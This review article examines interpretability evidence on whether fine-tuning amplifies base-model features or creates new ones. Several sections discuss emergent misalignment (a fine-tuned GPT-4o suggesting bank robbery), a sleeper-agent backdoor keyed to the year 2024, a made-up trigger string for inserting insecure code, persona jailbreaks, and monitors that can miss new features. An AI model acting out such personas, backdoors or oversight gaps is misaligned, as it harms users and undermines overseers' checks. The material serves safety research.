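# Evidence from Inside Language Models on Whether Fine-Tuning Amplifies Existing Features or Builds New Ones

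## How models represent concepts and what fine-tuning can change

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters, usually billions of numbers, until it predicts an enormous body of text well. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning is any training after that, from a few hundred examples of one narrow task to the long process that produces a chat assistant, and it can change behaviour a great deal. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, want to know whether the new behaviour uses mechanisms that pretraining had already built or new ones that fine-tuning creates.

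A chat model, for example, will usually refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Its base model refuses less often and may instead answer, repeat the question, or write more questions like it. Fine-tuning could have produced this difference in two ways. Pretraining text contains many dangerous requests and many refusals, so the base model may already have had an internal signal for each, which fine-tuning only had to strengthen or connect. Or the base model may have had neither signal, and fine-tuning created them. Transcripts alone cannot show which happened, because the chat model's refusals would look the same either way.

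### From base model to assistant

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a complete training history. It describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Post-training, the sequence of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into an assistant, took about nine days.

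Post-training typically combines three methods, according to *WildTrace* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses to prompts, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the common version, DPO, which directly raises the likelihood of the better response relative to the worse one, without reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a second network trained on human preferences or, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, a fixed rule that checks the answer.

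Any of these methods can train all of the model's parameters or only a small add-on, usually the low-rank adapter introduced in *LoRA* (2021). This approach freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, so the layer uses $W + BA$ instead. $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and the dimension they share is the rank. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Low rank also suits interpretability work, because a rank-one adapter can change its matrix's output along only one direction.

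Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A modern base model is therefore trained on more than raw web text. This complicates all the evidence that follows, because an assistant-like trait that researchers find in a base model may come partly from documents that closely resemble fine-tuning data.

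### Features, superposition and circuits

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer carries a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one position. Each part reads the vector and adds its result back:

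$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention output has been added. The residual stream is thus a running sum. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that this lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions from its parts. Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, so the original and fine-tuned models have vectors of the same size at the same places, and researchers can subtract one from the other.

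The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a concept as a direction $\phi$ in the space of possible vectors. The projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of $\phi$ pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. If a model had a direction for "this request is dangerous", the projection would be large on the bomb question and near zero on a question about soup. Here, a feature is such a direction together with the inputs that activate it and its effects on later layers. Fine-tuning might change any of these without changing the others.

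The assumption is an approximation. Barez and colleagues list concepts that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces, and they point out that a direction that controls refusal need not be the model's only representation of refusal. So if a search of a base model doesn't find a feature, the model may still represent the concept in another form.

Models also appear to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and a model can use these with some interference between concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the finding that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes them poor units of study.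 Superposition would explain this finding, though such neurons can also arise in networks with enough dimensions to represent each concept separately. If the hypothesis holds, fine-tuning can add a new feature even when no perpendicular direction is unused. The new feature's direction will overlap a little with some existing ones, so a slight resemblance to an existing direction is weak evidence that the new feature developed from it.

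To pull the crowded directions apart, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction for one entry. An entry together with its direction is called a latent. Training penalizes the reconstruction error. The standard version also penalizes the total size of the entries in $z$, which keeps most of them at zero on any given token. Researchers usually name a latent after the texts that activate it most.

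A latent is an estimate of a feature, and sometimes a bad one. Barez and colleagues describe latents that never fire, latents that duplicate each other, and dictionaries that differ depending on the random seed used in training. The reconstruction is also never perfect, and the variation it fails to capture, called the unexplained variance, may contain features missing from the dictionary.

Labels of this kind rest on correlation, and steering is the usual way to test them for cause and effect. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

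$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction $v$ may be a latent's decoder column, or the average activation on texts that show some behaviour minus the average on texts that do not. If adding $v$ makes a model refuse a harmless request, the direction has a causal influence on refusal. This does not establish how the model ordinarily comes to refuse, because adding $v$ may disturb several features at once or work through a mechanism the model rarely uses.

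Research on circuits tries to recover that route. A circuit is a part of the model's computation in which components or features feed into others across layers and together produce a behaviour. The best-known case is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and now reads "Mrs" again. An attention head in an early layer has marked each position with the token that came before it. A head in a later layer attends to the position marked "Mrs", which holds "Dalloway", and raises the probability of "Dalloway" as the next token. In the refusal example, fine-tuning could leave a "dangerous request" feature and a "decline" feature unchanged and build only the connection between them. The result would count as new if one is counting circuits, but not if one is counting features.

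### Comparing a model before and after

Model diffing means comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining, so its changes should be limited in scope and easier to trace than a whole model is to explain.

The simplest method is to train a sparse autoencoder on the base model, run both the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and look for latents whose activity has changed. This method can miss new features because a dictionary learned from the base model has no latents for features that model lacked. A crosscoder avoids this problem by training one dictionary on both models at once, giving each latent a separate direction for each model. However, it can make an old feature look new. Barez and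 colleagues warn that directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated old feature from a new one. They advise treating any feature that appears exclusive to one model as a hypothesis until further tests support it.

### The superficial alignment debate

The question took its familiar form in 2023, from two lines of work. One studied models' behaviour. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Just 13 of the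 1,000 examples showed the assistant turning down a harmful request, but the tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Ten of those prompts had malicious intent, and it responded safely to only six of them.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the tokens a chat model produces with those its base model would predict. They had the chat model (Llama 2, 7 billion parameters) answer 1,000 queries, then gave the base model each query plus the answer so far and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The models disagreed mostly on words that convey style or caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry".

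This measure is biased toward the hypothesis because the base model was always given the chat model's preceding words, and once an answer has begun with an apology, the rest is fairly easy to predict. Whether a model refuses can depend on a few early tokens, so average agreement can be high even when fine-tuning has greatly changed the model's behavior.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) disputed the claim about capabilities and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned models from three families on growing datasets. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Fine-tuning on the LIMA data raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test to 14.7%, while fine-tuning on the same number of mathematics examples raised it to 46.5%.

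Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace those words with the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, given access to the model's weights. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that pretraining makes this length small for many difficult tasks. For some tasks, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training shortened them by orders of magnitude.

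Even a precise version of the hypothesis leaves open whether fine-tuning amplifies existing features or builds new ones. Storing an arbitrary direction in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A budget of 151 kilobytes would therefore cover about 18 directions that the base model had never used, so a change that takes little information to describe can still introduce something new.

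The other early line of work did examine models' internals. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning produces new capabilities or modulates existing ones. They built small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance, including one that could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string. They fine-tuned this model to count a different letter, on data in which the two counts always differed by the same amount, so it could succeed by running the old counter and adding a constant. Across their set-ups, fine-tuning tended to put a thin "wrapper" like this over an ability that stayed intact. Pruning a few weights or neurons was often enough to restore the old behaviour, and so was a little further training on pretraining data.

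The artificial tasks make the result clear but limit how far it generalizes. Jain and colleagues gave their models an ability relevant to the new task before fine-tuning, and most of their evidence comes from toy models, with a supporting experiment on models trained on simple children's stories. Several early circuit studies in real language models suggested the same conclusion. But Minder and colleagues, reviewing this literature in 2025, judged that conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly shifts and repurposes existing capabilities "remains elusive".

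### Why the answer matters for safety

If fine-tuned behaviour runs through features of the base model, an auditor could inspect a base model once and learn something about all its descendants. Some evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. But if safety training is also just a wrapper over the base model's intact abilities, a customer who fine-tunes the model on a harmless task may remove that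 wrapper unintentionally, as Jain and colleagues warn from their experiments. If fine-tuning instead builds new features, an auditor who monitors a deployed assistant using a dictionary learned from its base model could miss them, since Barez and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder or simple detector trained on one checkpoint of a model works less well on another.

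## What would count as a new feature

An auditor needs a definition of a new feature before looking for one in a fine-tuned model, but researchers do not even agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and circuit nodes among the things papers have called features. Sharkey and colleagues admit that the field has no satisfying formal definition. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on whether they compare directions or what those directions do.

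### The three parts of a feature

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, set out a useful way to take a feature apart. They wanted to explain why a network forgets one task while it learns another, and they worked with a toy model and an image classifier, but the same algebra applies to language models. They write a layer's activation vector as a sum over features:

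$$h(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the input $x$ activates it. Later layers recover $f_i(x)$ with a readout vector $r_i$, chosen so that $r_i^\top h(x) \approx f_i(x)$, and use it in their own computations. A feature's direction, the inputs that activate it and its downstream effects therefore correspond to separate terms: $\phi_i$, $f_i$ and $r_i$.

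Direction alone is a poor guide to whether a feature is the same one as before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning applies the same rotation to $\phi_i$ and $r_i$, their product $r_i^\top \phi_i$ stays the same, so later layers receive the same signal and the model behaves as before, even though the feature's direction has changed. If only $\phi_i$ rotates, later layers receive a weaker signal, which Masip and colleagues call readout misalignment. As long as the feature has not come to overlap more with others, no information is lost, and realigning the readout restores performance.

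### Five kinds of change

In amplification, the direction and its effects stay the same, but the feature fires more strongly or more often. A researcher can check for this by running the base and fine-tuned models on the same texts and, for each model, ranking the texts by how far their activations project onto the direction. Amplification increases the projections but keeps the ranking the same. Both models must be given the same texts because a chat model that writes more apologies than its base model will activate its apology feature more often even if the feature hasn't changed.

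If fine-tuning changes what triggers a feature, the ranking of texts by how strongly they activate it also changes. Texts that used to leave the feature inactive now activate it, sometimes more strongly than its previous top examples. For example, a "dangerous request" feature that fired on crime fiction in the base model might fire on a politely worded question about locks in the chat model, while its direction and effects stay the same.

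Repurposing gives a direction a new effect without changing the direction or its inputs. Researchers can detect this by adding the same multiple of the direction to the base and chat models at the same layer and comparing what they write. If the base model starts describing explosives and the chat model starts refusing, the direction has a new effect. Barez and colleagues mention a case from pretraining, in which attention heads in the induction circuit later turn into heads that help a model infer a task from a few examples.

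A new feature is a direction carrying information that the base model neither represented nor used. In a steering experiment, it can look the same as a repurposed feature, because both have an effect in the fine-tuned model that they don't have in the base model. If a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations along one direction, can pick out the same inputs from the base model's activations, then fine-tuning has repurposed existing information. If thorough probing finds nothing, and the base model's later layers don't respond to the direction either, the feature is new.

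A circuit is new if it links features through a computation that the base model does not perform, whether or not the features themselves are new. To find one, a researcher changes the upstream feature directly in both the base and fine-tuned models and checks whether the downstream feature changes, which should happen only in the fine-tuned model.

These kinds overlap. In the earlier refusal example, fine-tuning builds only a link from "dangerous request" to "decline". A researcher who studies "decline" will report changed triggers, and one who studies "dangerous request" will report repurposing, though both describe the same few weights. Calling every strengthened link a new circuit would make new circuits very common. A claim that a circuit is new is stronger when the fine-tuned model computes an intermediate result that the base model never computes. The claim also has to be about the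 computation rather than its location, since Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists.

### The span argument

Papers often argue for reuse by writing the fine-tuned model's direction as a weighted sum of base-model directions. This alone proves nothing, because any $d$ linearly independent vectors span a $d$-dimensional space, so some weighted sum of them equals any given vector, even a random one. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model common in these experiments, has 2,304 dimensions, and researchers train dictionaries of 65,536 latents on it. Such a dictionary can express any direction fine-tuning could produce.

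One remedy is to require a sparse combination, of perhaps ten latents, but sparse combinations also need a baseline. A researcher could generate 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, pick the 64 closest to an unrelated random target, and combine them in the best proportions. The result would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the target, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. So chance alone could explain a similarity of 0.5 reached by searching a large dictionary for the 64 best-aligned latents.

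The other remedy is to require that the base model already use the combination. This means either that some input makes the base model produce the combination in its activations, or that later layers respond in a specific way when an experimenter adds it.

An example in three dimensions shows why both matter. Suppose the base model has two features, $h=(1,0,0)$ for "harmful request" and $a=(0,1,0)$ for "apology". After fine-tuning, the model writes three vectors of length 1 that nobody had seen in the base model. For each vector, $h$ and $a$ explain a share of the squared length equal to the sum of the squares of the first two coordinates.

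The first vector is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The old features explain $0.36 + 0.64 = 100\%$ of it, so it is not a new direction. The fine-tuned model may still process it in a new way. Suppose a neuron in a later layer adds the first two coordinates and fires when the total exceeds 1.2. If neither feature ever exceeds strength 1, the neuron never fires on either feature alone, but it fires on this vector, whose total is 1.4. If the base model has no such neuron, fine-tuning has built a new circuit from old features.

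The second vector is $(0, 0, 1)$, and the old features explain none of it. That makes it a candidate for a new feature, but the list of old features might be incomplete. Checking this requires adding $(0, 0, 1)$ to the base model and observing its output. If the base model switches to French, it already used this direction and the list was incomplete.

The third vector, $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, is the hardest to classify. The old features explain 36% of it. It could be the old $h$ rotated by 53 degrees, or some $h$ plus a new feature along the third axis. If every harmful request now produces this vector and the pure $(1,0,0)$ never appears, rotation is the better account. If the fine-tuned model still produces $(1,0,0)$ on some inputs, and the third coordinate varies independently of the first, fine-tuning has added a feature. A detector for $h$ will register 0.6 whenever the new vector appears,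 so a researcher who watches only $h$ will report that its triggers have changed when the real cause is a new feature that overlaps it.

Directions in real models tend to resemble the third vector. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B's chat version from 64 latents of a dictionary trained on the base model. The refusal direction is the chat model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. The rebuilt version had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the original, or about 26% of the squared length. The researchers chose the latents for firing more on harmful prompts, not for alignment with the refusal direction, so the random baseline above does not apply directly. Their causal test is better evidence. When they removed the rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations, the share of safe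 responses to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%, the same as when they removed the original. Adding the rebuilt direction to harmless prompts produced refusals only about half the time. A quarter of the squared length was evidently enough to switch refusal off, so the percentage explained is a poor measure of how much of the behaviour the old features account for.

### Does novelty depend on the dictionary?

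Suppose someone trains a larger dictionary on the toy base model, and it contains a third latent, $(0,0,1)$. The old features then explain all three vectors completely, so nothing counts as new any more, even though neither model has changed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They called a latent in a larger dictionary novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in a smaller one was below 0.7. Many latents met this test, and adding them to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information it had missed. But both dictionaries described the same unchanged model, so the same test would find novel latents after fine-tuning even if fine-tuning had created no features. Leask and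 colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is "subjective". The threshold is also a choice, since they used 0.4 for dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B.

Besides size, the random seed also has a large effect on which latents a dictionary learns. Barez and colleagues report that two dictionaries trained with different seeds often share fewer than half their latents. Sharkey and colleagues describe a finding that dictionaries trained on pretraining text usually lack good latents for refusal, while those trained on chat-formatted text have them. They also point out that making dictionaries ever larger and sparser eventually produces one latent for each data point. Such a dictionary would simply list what the base model computed on each data point.

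A researcher can accept all of this and still have a workable definition of novelty by comparing the dictionary's failures with a control. Galichin and colleagues did this for six base models and their chat versions. Moving from web text to chat text, with the base model unchanged, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same kind of text added another 2–3%. Most of the dictionary's extra failure therefore came from the change of text. This comparison could miss rare new features, because unexplained variance is an average over many tokens, and a feature that fires on one request in ten thousand would barely affect it.

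Intervention depends less on the choice of dictionary, because whether the base model's later layers respond to a direction is a fact about its weights. A dictionary can suggest candidate directions, which steering and ablation can then test. I don't think this fully answers the objection, because the experimenter still chooses the strength, layer and prompts. The base model will also respond only weakly to some directions, so their novelty is a matter of degree.

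### Hard cases

Leask and colleagues use the example of a "blue square". A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, because the training penalty is lower when one latent is active instead of two. A "blue square" latent that appears only in the fine-tuned model's dictionary may therefore result from the penalty and correspond to nothing in the model. If the model's response to a blue square is its response to blue plus its response to square, nothing is new. If a later layer responds only when both are present, fine-tuning has built a new circuit. If that layer also writes its result along a separate direction, and no direction in the base model tracked that result, the separate direction is a new feature.

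Names require similar care. Leask and colleagues found that a latent for Einstein decomposes into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Those parts fit Max Planck just as well, so whatever distinguishes Einstein must lie in the remainder.

Suppose developers fine-tune a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a meaningless string such as "qz-417". The base model already represented the characters. If the string now activates an old "sabotage" direction, that direction's triggers have changed, and the link from the string to the direction is a small new circuit. If the model also forms a single direction for the whole string, which would have served no purpose in the base model, that direction is a new feature.

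It is difficult to tell an amplified feature from a new one. Barez and colleagues describe a test on a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. The researchers built a detector from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers' explanation was that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If they are right, the high score is weak evidence that the trigger activated an existing concept of danger.

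A base model may also represent something it never acts on. If fine-tuning attaches a behaviour to that representation, this is repurposing under the definitions above. But *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding that a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform a task. On that view, the base model had no representation, and fine-tuning created one. The disagreement is about what "represent" means, and researchers can avoid it by reporting separately whether the information was present and whether the model used it.

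The last hard case is a feature too weak to detect in the base model. Minder and colleagues show that the penalty used to train a standard crosscoder can shrink a weak base direction to exactly zero. To address this, they find the multiple of the chat model's direction that best fits the base model's activations and divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near zero suggests a new feature, though superposition can raise the ratio slightly above zero even when the feature is new. Such a measurement can establish only an upper limit, for example that the feature was at most 2% as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

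### Decodable, used and within reach

Arguments about whether the base model "already had" something often conflate three questions: whether a probe can decode the information, whether the model uses it, and whether the right prompt would bring out the behaviour.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, separated the first two. They trained small networks, of an older type than today's language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% when the training data contained mixed tenses and 50% by chance. Much of the information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy in the same type of network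 dropped to about 61%. So a probe that succeeds on a fine-tuned model may be detecting something left from pretraining that plays no part in the new behaviour.

Later work found the same gap in language models. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares how often a linear readout recovers the answer that the evidence supports with how often the model's yes-or-no output gives that answer. A positive difference indicates information that the model holds but does not express. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a case among tool-using agents in which a probe scored 99% but the model still failed to act. One reason, according to *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), is that probes pick up directions that predict a concept but have little influence on later layers. Restricting probes to influential directions made steering much more effective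 and reduced accuracy only slightly.

There is a mathematical side to this, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, and let $\Sigma_W$ describe how activations vary within each group. The standard linear probe points along

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

which differs from $\Delta\mu$ because it gives less weight to dimensions that vary for unrelated reasons. This matters for comparisons between models. If fine-tuning changes only the unrelated variation, $\Delta\mu$ stays where it was and the probe turns. A researcher who compares probes would then see a new direction where the concept had not moved.

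Prompting answers the third question, but it can mislead in both directions. A base model given three refusals in its prompt may write a fourth by continuing the pattern, without any of the mechanisms the chat model uses to recognize a harmful request. A base model may also have every feature a behaviour needs but never show the behaviour, because no prompt that anyone tried activates those features together.

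### What each test can show

Transferring a direction means computing it in one model and adding it to the other, and the result depends on which model's later layers process it. Minder and colleagues added chat latents to base activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, which tests whether the latents affect the chat model's output. Testing whether the base model could already respond to them requires running the base model's own later layers.

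Ablation means removing a direction to see whether the behaviour disappears. Barez and colleagues warn that if the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still have been using the information, because another pathway may carry it too. The strongest case for a new feature would therefore combine several results: ablation destroys the behaviour in the fine-tuned model, base dictionaries of several sizes fail to reconstruct the direction, probes do not detect the information in the base model, and transfer has no specific effect even after a correction for rotation.

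| Test | A positive result shows | It does not show | A negative result shows | It does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the fine-tuned direction from a few latents of a base dictionary | The base model had directions that can make up this one | That the base model ever combined them, or that they cause the behaviour | This dictionary lacks the parts | That the base model lacks them; another size, seed or training text may reveal them |
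| Steer the base model along a direction found in its own activations | Its later layers can turn the direction into the behaviour | That ordinary inputs ever activate the direction so strongly | This direction fails at this layer and strength | That the behaviour needs new features; several old ones may have to act together |
| Transfer a direction from the fine-tuned model to the base model | The base model can already respond to it | That the base model ever writes it | The base model does not respond to it in this form | That the feature is new; it may have rotated |
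| Ablate the direction in the fine-tuned model | The behaviour depends on something the ablation removed | Whether the direction is old or new | The behaviour survives without this direction | That the model does not use it; a backup pathway may have taken over |
| Sample the base model many times | The behaviour is within the base model's reach | That both models produce it by the same mechanism | The behaviour is rare or absent with these prompts | That the underlying features are missing |

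## Existing features that fire more strongly: the misaligned persona features

The best-known case for amplification comes from emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers to questions about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers propose that GPT-4o had learned to represent villains and cynics from pretraining text, and that training on bad advice made those representations more active whatever the subject.

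### How OpenAI found the toxic persona

GPT-4o became misaligned in this way after fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of eight fields, including law and mathematics, and to a lesser degree after fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tuning on correct answers in the same fields had no such effect. To see what the bad datasets had changed, Wang and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on any one token. They trained it on middle-layer activations from the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining documents, but did the fine-tuning and steering on the chat model.

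Next they ran the chat model on 44 prompts, such as "hey I feel bored", before and after fine-tuning, and computed how much each latent's average activation had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar z_i^{\,\mathrm{before}}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the average activation of latent $i$ over all tokens outside the system message. They averaged this increase over nine misaligned models and numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

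A high rank shows that a latent changed, but not that it affects behaviour. So the researchers steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 latents, adding the latent's direction at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the typical size of an activation vector. They took the 40 that produced the most misalignment, tried each at 15 strengths, and chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment and read the texts that activated each one.

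Latent #10, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" latent, had the strongest effect. In pretraining documents it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. Its peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93. Adding the latent to the original chat model produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain. For example, when asked for one wish, the steered model answered that it would want control over the lives of all people. Subtracting the latent from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

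Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including one that fires on long passages of satirical bad advice. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a satire latent caused factual errors.

The researchers also investigated why training on bad advice would activate a misaligned persona. They steered the original model with latent #10 and measured its loss (how badly it predicted the answers) on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every incorrect-advice dataset and rose on almost all the correct ones. Gradient descent could therefore reduce the loss on the narrow task just by turning this latent up, which would also bring out the persona's other behaviors.

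Fine-tuning also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), a follow-up with the same dictionary, found that the latent whose activation fell most fires strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the weakened latents that best reduced misalignment when added back had little effect when subtracted from the original model. Losing them apparently makes misalignment possible but causes little of it.

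### Replications on open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-4o's weights, so the result needed repeating in other models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) independently reported similar results in two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's, and looked for the latents whose directions were closest to this difference. In Llama, these included one that fires on "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks asking the model to be evil and another for emotional manipulation. Removing ten such latents at a single layer reduced misalignment considerably but did not eliminate it. The features were fairly stable, with 145 of the top 200 latents the same across three Llama fine-tuning runs with different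 random seeds.

However, those ten latents accounted for only a small part of what had changed. Their cosine similarities with Llama's activation difference ranged from 0.08 to 0.13. If the ten directions were mutually perpendicular, they would explain about 11% of the difference's squared length. Much of the rest may be unrelated to misalignment, since the model was also learning to write in the style of its medical dataset.

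Arditi and Chen were surprised to find that many of the same "bad" features also became more active in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though usually by less. They suggested, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and that almost any further training weakens that suppression.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, designed their replication to handle this problem. For each of three subjects (medicine, law and security), they fine-tuned one copy of a model on subtly harmful answers and another on good ones, then compared the two copies. Changes that any medical training would cause, for example, should cancel out. However, a latent can score highly because training on the good answers lowered it, even if training on the harmful answers didn't raise it above its level in the original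 model.

Vetter and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to 17–35% of test questions, while fine-tuning on the good answers produced almost none. Only 7–27% of latents shifted at all, depending on the model and layer, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no evident connection with misalignment; some, for example, responded to the layout of a conversation. The researchers read the latents' descriptions and chose 126 candidates across the four models, favouring themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm.

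About a fifth of the candidates induced misalignment when added to the models fine-tuned on good answers. The most powerful was a Gemma 3 latent that fires on attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" version of itself. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, against at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Qwen's best latent reached only 16%, less than fine-tuning did. As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 latents each, drawn at random from the 200 that had risen most. The best misalignment rate for these averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2–5% for the chosen candidates, which rules out that strong steering with any latent makes a model malicious.

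### When the size of the shift misleads

The random latents in that control had also risen after harmful fine-tuning, but steering with them had almost no effect. Among the candidates, the size of the shift did not predict the steering effect. A Gemma 2 latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by size of shift in every subject and produced about 10% misalignment. Another, for megalomaniacal declarations, ranked between 74th and 330th and produced misalignment in more than a third of answers. In Gemma 3, a latent for advocating lethal force induced misalignment when added, but it was less active in the model trained on harmful security advice than in its well-trained counterpart, so an increase in this latent did not cause that model's misalignment.

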